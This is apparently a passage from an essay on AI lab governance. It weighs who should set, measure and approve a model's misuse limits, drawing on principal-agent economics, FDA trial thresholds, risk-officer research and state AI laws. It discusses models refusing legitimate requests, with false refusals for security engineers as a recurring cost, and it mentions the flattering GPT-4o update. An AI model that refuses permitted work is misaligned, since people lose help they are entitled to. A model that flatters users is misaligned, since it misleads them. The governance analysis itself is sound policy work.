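A boss's right to overrule a subordinate can reduce how much they both learn. The subordinate does less research when he expects to be overruled. If their interests differ enough, he also has a reason to withhold information, since a better-informed boss will overrule him more often. A product team might hand over as few test logs as possible for the same reason. When their interests are closer, though, a subordinate may tell a boss more than an independent colleague would.

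The boss in Aghion and Tirole's model approves projects she doesn't understand because she expects even the subordinate's favourite to be no worse than doing nothing. A reviewer who thinks an unexamined launch could do serious harm can refuse to approve it until she understands it. Their model is also about finding good projects. They point out that closer checking makes subordinates behave better when everyone knows in advance what counts as wrongdoing, as with embezzlement. A misuse limit written before the tests is closer to that case than to a search for good projects. They also note that companies traditionally keep central control of decisions that could hurt the rest of the firm. By the same reasoning, it is a poor idea to leave decisions that could hurt people outside the firm to a product team.

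### A gatekeeper blamed only for harm

A safety team that hears only about incidents will tend to make the model refuse too much. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion article, makes this argument about the FDA. When the agency approves a bad drug, newspapers can name the victims, but the people who die waiting for a good one go unnoticed, in what the article calls "an invisible graveyard".

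In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated how strict drug trials should be. Under the usual standard, an ineffective drug should have at most a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. The best limit depends on the disease, because wrongly rejecting a drug does more harm when patients are dying and have no alternative.

An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) sets out the method:

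1. They scored the severity of 25 leading causes of death from 0 to 1, using the deaths and disability each causes among the people who have it. This is the cost, per patient, of rejecting a drug that works.
2. They put the cost of approving a useless drug at 0.07 per patient, based on the harm that medical treatment does in the United States.
3. They assumed that half of the drugs in trials work.
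4. They added the harm from the trial itself, which exposes some patients to a useless drug or delays a good one for everybody else.
5. They found the trial size and the limit on false approvals that together minimised the expected harm.

| Disease | Severity | Best limit on false approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
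| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The 2019 version gives similar ranges, 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

In the 2015 figures, the 2.5% standard is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for five. A list of leading causes of death overrepresents the diseases for which a strict standard does the most damage, so this count is weaker evidence than it seems for the complaint about cautious gatekeepers. A regulator that simply feared blame would be too strict for every disease. The errors in both directions suggest that the main problem is using one number for all of them, which Montazerhodjat and Lo trace to quality testing in manufacturing. Their results depend on rough inputs, such as assuming the same harm from side effects for every drug, and at least one of them disclosed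 a financial relationship that might be relevant.

The convention has lasted. The FDA has drafted guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine trial results with earlier evidence. But according to a blog post, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the guidance's first proposed approach to trial design still starts from the rate of false approvals.

The calculation is a good argument for an AI lab to set different refusal thresholds for different kinds of request, but a weaker one for a single owner. A lab could judge a separate safety team on both false refusals and missed attacks, without tying its pay to sales. The team would then have a reason to care about both errors, although someone would still have to decide how much each one counts.

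### Shorter release cycles

Every handover between teams takes time, and OpenAI gave faster releases as a reason for moving safety under research. A five-day wait for approval matters much more when a model will be replaced next month than when it will stay in use for a year.

Aghion and Tirole also work out how long a boss should investigate before she gives up and approves. In a simplified version, suppose that the launch a product team proposes is worth, on average, 80% as much as the best possible version, and that a reviewer has a 5% chance each day of working out what the best version is. One more day of review costs a day's use of the proposed version, or 0.8. It also brings a 5% chance of gaining 0.2 on every day that remains. The two are equal when 80 days remain:

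0.8 / (0.05 × 0.2) = 80

If the model will be obsolete in 90 days, she should investigate for ten days and then approve. If it will be obsolete in 60 days, she should approve immediately without investigating, so a separate reviewer is of no use.

The answer changes if some proposals do serious harm. If this lowers the average value of a proposal to 20% of the best version's, the reviewer should keep investigating until only five days remain (0.2 / (0.05 × 0.8)), even if that leaves almost no time to use the model. Faster releases justify lighter review only where mistakes are fairly mild. Urgent repairs are less of a problem if one person can tighten a filter alone.

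### Security staff inside product teams

Software companies have tried to avoid these delays by moving security work into the teams that write the code. *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022) collects advice from practitioners, who recommend placing security staff in those teams or making one developer a "security champion" with a special interest in the subject. They would keep the central security team, but have it do less of the daily testing and take on a governance role. This advice is opinion, not a measurement of which arrangement produces safer software.

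The measured evidence is thin. *Secure Scrum* (2015) reports a test with three student teams, one of which built security into its normal planning. That team's software had significantly fewer vulnerabilities than the other teams', which had 18 and 12, but the team also got less done. Because only one team used the method, the difference could easily reflect who was on that team.

*Security Incentivization* (Rass, Pinzger and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 84 students in 14 teams. Automated scanners counted security problems per line of code. Some teams earned bonus points when this figure fell between project stages, and the others were graded the same way but without the bonus. The rewarded teams finished with significantly fewer problems per line, an estimated reduction of about a third. The amount of code grew similarly in both groups, so the rewarded teams had not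 lowered the figure by writing more code.

So people who build a product will also make it safer if someone measures and rewards safety, which supports the case for a single owner. But the students were working for grades, without the launch deadlines that developers face, and the scanners counted only the kinds of flaw they could detect. A lab has no scanner that counts successful misuse. Neither experiment compared security staff inside product teams with a central team, so neither shows which does better.

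### Many signatures

A single owner can't blame anyone else for a bad decision. When several teams sign off, each may rely on the others to catch problems, as perhaps happened when three Meta departments approved the company's chatbot rules.

Aghion and Tirole show how this can happen among owners who split a firm's profit equally. Each pays the full cost of his own checking but gets only a share of the benefit. To put numbers on it, suppose that learning the truth about a launch is worth one unit, and that a reviewer who wants a chance E of learning it has to spend E² units of effort. One reviewer who gets the whole benefit will choose a 50% chance. The table shows what happens with more:

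| Reviewers | Chance that anyone learns the truth, if they split the benefit | Same, if each gets the whole benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 36% | 56% |
| 3 | 33% | 61% |

When three reviewers split the benefit, together they find out less than one would alone. Other assumptions about effort can reverse this. For example, if a quick check takes little effort and a thorough one is almost impossible, adding reviewers helps even when they split the benefit.

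The right-hand column gives the best reply to the argument. Each signer's responsibilities matter more than the number of signers. Sarbanes-Oxley, for example, requires two executives to each certify the same accounts in full. A lab could similarly hold its safety reviewer fully responsible for missed attacks that a proper review would have found, whatever the product team had concluded.

### Two advocates

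*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives the main theoretical argument against a single owner, or at least against a single investigator. Its question is why courts hear a prosecutor and a defence lawyer when one neutral person could look for the truth.

Suppose a lab has to decide whether to loosen a filter, tighten it or leave it alone. An investigator can look for evidence that the filter blocks honest researchers and evidence that attackers are getting through. Each search takes $10,000 worth of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. If she finds only one kind of evidence, the lab changes the filter accordingly. If she finds both or neither, the lab leaves it alone.

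The lab can't easily write a contract that pays for good evidence, so it pays her a bonus if her work leads to a change. One search gives her a 40% chance of the bonus. Two searches give her a 48% chance (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because a second discovery would cancel out the first. The second search costs her another $10,000 of effort but raises her chance by only eight percentage points, so the bonus has to be $125,000 to make that search worthwhile. With that bonus, the lab pays her $60,000 on average for $20,000 of effort. If each search succeeded 60% of the time, no bonus would be enough, since the second search would make a change less likely.

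Now suppose the lab hires two partisans. One earns a bonus only if the lab loosens the filter, and the other only if the lab tightens it. Each wins 24% of the time, so a bonus of about $41,700 is enough to make the effort worthwhile. The lab pays $20,000 on average for both searches, a third of what the neutral investigator costs.

The result assumes that the lab can't pay directly for each piece of evidence. If it could, one investigator would search just as hard, at least in this model, though *Partisan Advocates* argues that partisans would still be cheaper. The result also assumes that the advocates can't forge or hide evidence and that someone else weighs it fairly.

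*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) points out that when one advocate finds something early, the other may stop looking because he can no longer win. The lab can pay him extra to continue, or have one side investigate first and then offer the other a bonus set according to what the first side found. The second approach is cheaper, but it either takes longer or leaves less time for each search, which brings back the problem of speed.

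Dishonesty is a more serious problem. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) notes that in an earlier model, two opposed parties who could not misrepresent the evidence always informed a decision-maker better than her own neutral inquiry did. When they can misrepresent it, the neutral inquiry is sometimes better. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, find that adding an opponent helps the decision-maker if the opponent would lose a lot by misreporting. Repeat checks like those in Gujarat could create such a loss.

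*Three Stories on Influence* (Herlem, 2017) compares two advocates with one partisan who reports on everything, and finds that the advocates do better when one side of the question is much more uncertain than the other. Misuse limits fit this condition well, since a lab knows far more about its false refusals than about the harm it has enabled.

None of this rules out a single decision-maker. The lab in the example has one, and a chief executive who hears from a product team and a safety team could be one too. But the argument holds only if that person wants the right answer. Sanesi and Vaccari warn that better information can leave society no better off, because the decision-maker uses it for her own ends. A chief executive who gains from the launch may favour it even after hearing excellent cases from both teams.

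### When each arrangement does better

A single owner does best when harm is easy to see, as when users complained about the flattering GPT-4o update. A second team is valuable when harm is hidden, because it looks for harm that nobody has reported.

It also matters whether the lab can undo a mistake. Aghion and Tirole describe an intermediate arrangement in which the subordinate can start without permission, and the boss can stop him later but loses something by doing so. She steps in only when the mistake is bad enough to justify that loss. This would suit a small change to a filter on routine coding requests, which a lab can reverse the same day. It wouldn't suit a change to a filter on dangerous biology, because the lab can't take back instructions that someone has already read. A developer also can't recall a model that people have downloaded. In such cases, the second opinion has to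 come before the release.

Finally, a second team needs to know something the first doesn't. *Eliciting Information from Opposing Factions* (2022) finds that opposing sides can often inform a decision-maker if each knows something the other can't predict. Virologists, incident responders and people who investigate banned accounts know things about misuse that a model's builders probably don't. But a reviewer who has read only the product team's summary knows nothing extra, so a single owner would lose little by doing without her.

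These conditions can conflict. Help with a new kind of biological weapon would be hard to detect and impossible to undo, which favours a separate reviewer. But when a model is new, the team that built it may have almost all the knowledge of what it can do. For the reviewer's sign-off to be a useful second opinion, the lab has to give her access to the model early enough to learn what the builders know, and accept a delay if she needs longer.

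## Which parts of the job to separate

A lab can give some of the six tasks behind a misuse limit to a product owner and the rest to someone else, since some are much safer for a product owner to handle than others.

The case for separation is strongest for measurement, as the Gujarat pollution audits suggest. The product team still has to help testers get the best performance from the model. But someone else should choose the test requests, decide how many runs count, and write the rule for grading ambiguous answers, all before the first run.

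The product owner can draft a limit, since she knows what is technically possible. Someone who gains nothing from the launch should approve the limit, as a drug company's quality unit approves specifications. The same division between drafting and approval applies to a cap on false refusals.

When a limit is set matters, as well as who sets it. If a lab publishes a threshold before it has any results, outsiders can see whether the lab later changed it. Publishing the exact threshold might help attackers, but the lab could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the document that contains it. A hash is a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal what the text says. When the lab later releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the text hasn't changed.

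Revising a limit needs the same approval as setting one. If the change comes late, the lab can report the current model's results under both the old and new limits.

A product owner can still decide on changes that are easy to undo, but she shouldn't have the final say on releasing a much more capable model or loosening a filter on dangerous biology.

Whoever is responsible for the model's usefulness should never grant exceptions to its misuse limits, and exceptions should expire. Suppose a large customer needs lighter filters for 30 days while it repairs its own product. If the exception lasts until somebody cancels it, a busy safety team may leave it in place for a year. If it ends automatically, the account manager has to make the case again. Inaction then restores the limit, whereas in export licensing it lets the sale go ahead. People can still renew exceptions out of habit, so a lab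 might require a more senior approver for each renewal and tell the board how many exceptions are open.

Checking the whole belongs to someone who did none of the other five tasks.

### The three lines model

Many large companies already divide risk work in a similar way, using the three lines model. The first line is the managers who run a business and are responsible for its risks. The second is a risk or compliance team that advises and challenges those managers. The third is internal audit, whose staff check everyone else's risk work and report to the board rather than to the executives.

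*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies this to AI developers. Research leads and product managers, up to the chief technology or scientific officer, would be responsible for the risks of what they build. A team led by a chief risk officer would challenge them, alongside the lawyers. The head of internal audit would report to a committee of the board.

This arrangement keeps one advantage of a single owner, because the people closest to a risk remain responsible for it. Schuett advises against splitting that responsibility between several executives because that can leave nobody clearly in charge. He also suggests that companies generally not ask their existing safety, ethics or policy teams to challenge the people responsible for a risk, since these teams rarely see risk management as their job. That advice would be hard to follow at a lab where those teams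 include most of the people who understand the tests.

A risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and an internal auditor tells it how far to trust that estimate. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that the people who build a model often test it too, and may play down worrying results without realising it. Internal auditors could question convenient interpretations at the meetings where staff discuss those results. They could also look for tests that nobody ran, hire outsiders to attack the company's systems, and take complaints from employees who don't trust their managers. Outside auditors may lack context and see only one moment in time, so he wants companies to use both internal and outside auditors.

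None of the leading developers appeared to have an internal audit function when Schuett made this proposal, though he relied on public information. A company that sets one up today might still use it mainly to audit its accounts, which is what most internal auditors are trained to do.

Schuett admits that internal audit has several limits. It adds friction, and a serious finding could delay a release by weeks or months. Senior managers can informally influence auditors, even those who are formally independent. The benefits depend on capable people, and few know both AI and auditing. Critics of the three lines model also argue that risk teams are too close to the people making the profits and may not notice that those people choose what to show them.

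The model is popular, but the evidence that it works is poor. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model reported that their organisation followed it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Some research covers internal audit alone. In one survey of 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers whose business units had been audited perceived a greater fall in risk than other managers did, but they might simply have wanted the audit to have been worthwhile.

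### Risk managers in American banks

There is better evidence on whether the standing of a risk manager matters. In a 2013 paper in the *Journal of Finance*, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied more than 70 of the largest listed US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. They used the companies' public filings to score how strong and independent each one's risk management was. The score combined several facts:

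- whether the bank had a chief risk officer, and whether that person was an executive officer
- whether the risk officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with banking experience, and how often it met

They then measured tail risk, the size of a bank's losses when things go very badly, as the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 or 13 days). Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had lower tail risk during it, along with fewer bad loans, higher profits and better returns for shareholders. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next.

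This doesn't prove that powerful risk officers prevented losses. Cautious directors might both appoint a strong risk officer and avoid risky mortgages, in which case the bank would have done well without the officer. Comparing each bank with itself in different years controls for lasting differences between banks, but a new chief executive could still change the risk officer's standing and the bank's strategy at the same time. A bank's culture also seems to persist. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that banks that did badly in the 1998 crisis tended to do badly again a decade later.

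The score also combines a risk officer's status with his financial stake in the company's growth, which a lab would want to keep separate. An officer who earns nearly as much as the chief executive has high status, but if much of his pay is in shares, he also gains a lot when the company grows.

In 2012, Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board rather than the chief executive had better share returns and profits during the financial crisis. The reporting line may not have caused the difference, since a board that wants to hear from its risk officer directly is probably more careful in other ways.

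The bank results probably apply only partly to AI labs. A bank's bad loans eventually reduce its share price, so a strong risk officer protects the shareholders. Misuse of a lab's model mostly harms people outside the company, so a strong risk officer might cost the shareholders money, and they would have less reason to want one.

### Pay, tenure and access to the board

European Union law already protects risk managers at banks. Large banks can't remove the head of risk management without the board's approval, and that person can go directly to the board. Banks must also pay risk staff according to how well they do their own jobs, regardless of the profits of the units they oversee.

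An AI lab could copy these rules, but employees' shares would complicate the rule on pay. Safety staff at a company preparing to go public may own a lot of its stock, and a separate reporting line doesn't change what they gain from a successful launch. The lab could pay its risk officer mostly in cash and judge the officer on both kinds of error.

A fixed term would make it harder to replace an officer after an unwelcome decision. A four-year term, with earlier removal only by a board vote and for recorded reasons, would cover many model releases. But a fixed term would also make a poor officer harder to replace, and an officer who stays too long may grow reluctant to question past decisions, as Moore, Tetlock and colleagues feared auditors would.

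Access to the board works best as a routine. If the officer has to request a meeting, the chief executive can infer that the officer is about to object. A private meeting with the directors every month avoids this because it takes place whether or not something is wrong.

### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring independence inside a lab. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives one way to comply. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, requires a lab's framework to describe how the lab allocates responsibility for these risks.

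The code then gives an example of a suitable arrangement, which closely resembles the three lines. A board committee oversees the risks, and an executive such as the head of research or product manages them. Another executive, who can't also run research or product development, monitors and supports that work. An internal auditor or someone similar tells the board whether the system for managing risk is adequate. At OpenAI, one vice president runs both research and safety, so the company would need someone else in the monitoring role to match this arrangement.

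A large lab that follows all of this counts as having met the code's requirement on responsibilities. It can divide responsibilities differently if its own structure justifies that, so the independent executive is not strictly required. The code also generally expects a lab to use outside evaluators with no financial or management ties to the lab, and to justify using none. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can demand information, seek access to models or recall them starting on 2 August 2026.

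California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most heavily to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its main section, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires these companies to publish a framework that covers their thresholds, use of outside assessors and internal governance. The section doesn't specify what that governance should be, so a lab could apparently let its head of product decide everything if it described this accurately.

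The company must publish its framework and comply with it, so writing a separate decision-maker into the framework would turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But the company could change the framework later, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons. It may therefore be able to alter a threshold, launch a model and explain the change almost a month later.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires disclosure but not independence. The original version went slightly further by requiring developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, but the amended law replaced the safety protocol containing that duty with a framework like California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that legislators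 also dropped outside audits. The requirements could still become stricter, because the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That department also supervises banks, so it is familiar with the role of risk officers.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have an outside audit every year from 2028, but it requires independence only of the auditor. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The developer pays the auditor but can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version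 of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report.

The auditor has to report whether the company substantially complied with the law and explain any material departures. The report must also assess internal controls, including how the company empowers the senior staff who carry out its obligations. This could reveal that a safety officer has no real power. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether a threshold is in the right place. The company chooses its auditor and can hire a different one the next year, although Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify as auditors at first.

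Illinois also requires large developers to let employees raise concerns anonymously, update those employees monthly, and send summaries to officers and directors every quarter, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

All three state laws deal with catastrophes, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. For hacking, they cover attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision. If a criminal asks a model for an exploit and then runs the attack himself, the laws probably don't cover it. So they do little about the threshold that determines whether a security engineer gets her exploit.

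### One disputed test under three arrangements

Suppose a lab is about to release a model that is very good at finding software flaws. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, would limit such a model's advanced hacking abilities to users who pass identity checks. The lab does this and filters everyone else's requests. It has built a new filter that would halve false refusals for security engineers. A rule the lab wrote six months ago allows the new filter to replace the old one only if it misses at most 16 of 200 test attacks (8%).

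In the test, 22 attacks get through, which is 11%. The product team disputes nine of these, arguing that the exploit code doesn't run or that anyone could copy it from a public tutorial. Without those nine, the total would be 13, or 6.5%, and the filter would pass.

Suppose also that careful outside experts would agree with the team about four of the nine answers and disagree about the other five, though nobody at the lab knows this yet. The filter then has 18 misses, or 9%, so it should fail.

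With a single owner, the head of product sets the rule, runs the test and decides. Her engineers reread the 22 misses and strike out nine. They don't reread the 178 attacks that the filter apparently stopped, where they might have found partial answers that should count as misses. She reports a miss rate of 6.5%, and the new filter goes live on Thursday. The team reaches its decision in a day, and the engineers are right about four of the nine answers they struck out. But they are wrong about the other five, and nobody can correct those because nobody outside the team learns there was a dispute.

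**A separate team measures the owner's results.** A testing team under another executive chooses the attacks and writes the grading rule in advance. An answer counts as a miss if a competent programmer could get the code working within an hour and couldn't easily find it elsewhere. The team applies the rule to all 200 attacks, accepts four of the objections and reports a 9% miss rate.

The head of product still decides. She points out that a filter with a true miss rate of exactly 8% would do at least this badly by chance about a third of the time. This is correct, but a filter that really missed 10% of attacks would also pass by chance about a fifth of the time. The lab agreed on a limit of 16 misses to avoid this argument in launch week. She launches anyway. The lab now has an unbiased result and a record that she overruled it, which may make her more careful next time. Griffin and Tang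 found the same weakness at the rating agency, where better information did not change the decision.

**A separate decider, with appeal to the board.** The same 9% goes to a chief risk officer who runs neither research nor products. He lets the model launch on Thursday with the old filter and asks for the new one to be fixed before it is used. The head of product appeals to the board's risk committee, and the old filter stays on during the appeal. The directors read the five disputed answers, along with a note from internal audit on how the testers graded them, and uphold the decision. Two weeks later, the engineers have reduced the misses to 15, and the new filter goes live. The delay means two more weeks of unnecessary refusals.

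This arrangement gets the right answer here, but the chief executive still has authority over both sides. He may set the risk officer's pay, and he talks to the directors more often than the risk officer does. On Tuesday he might mention how much the new filter matters to an important customer. The risk officer, who was unsure about the five answers, might then find the product team's case convincing. The two people entitled to appeal would then agree, so nobody would appeal and the board would never hear about it.

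A lab could reduce this risk by automatically sending the measured result to the board whenever the decision departs from it. The testing team would not need anyone's permission to reach the board. The arrangement would still depend on directors being willing to oppose a successful chief executive over five transcripts.

An outside auditor might catch what the directors missed. If the lab had put the 8% rule in its published framework, the auditor could find the original 22 misses in the logs and ask why the lab had counted only 13. But she would have to judge whether the five disputed answers amounted to a material departure from the rule, and the lab would soon decide whether to rehire her. Executives would have less power over that decision if the board's independent directors chose the auditor, and the lab would have none if a third party assigned her at random from a pool of qualified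 firms, as in Gujarat.
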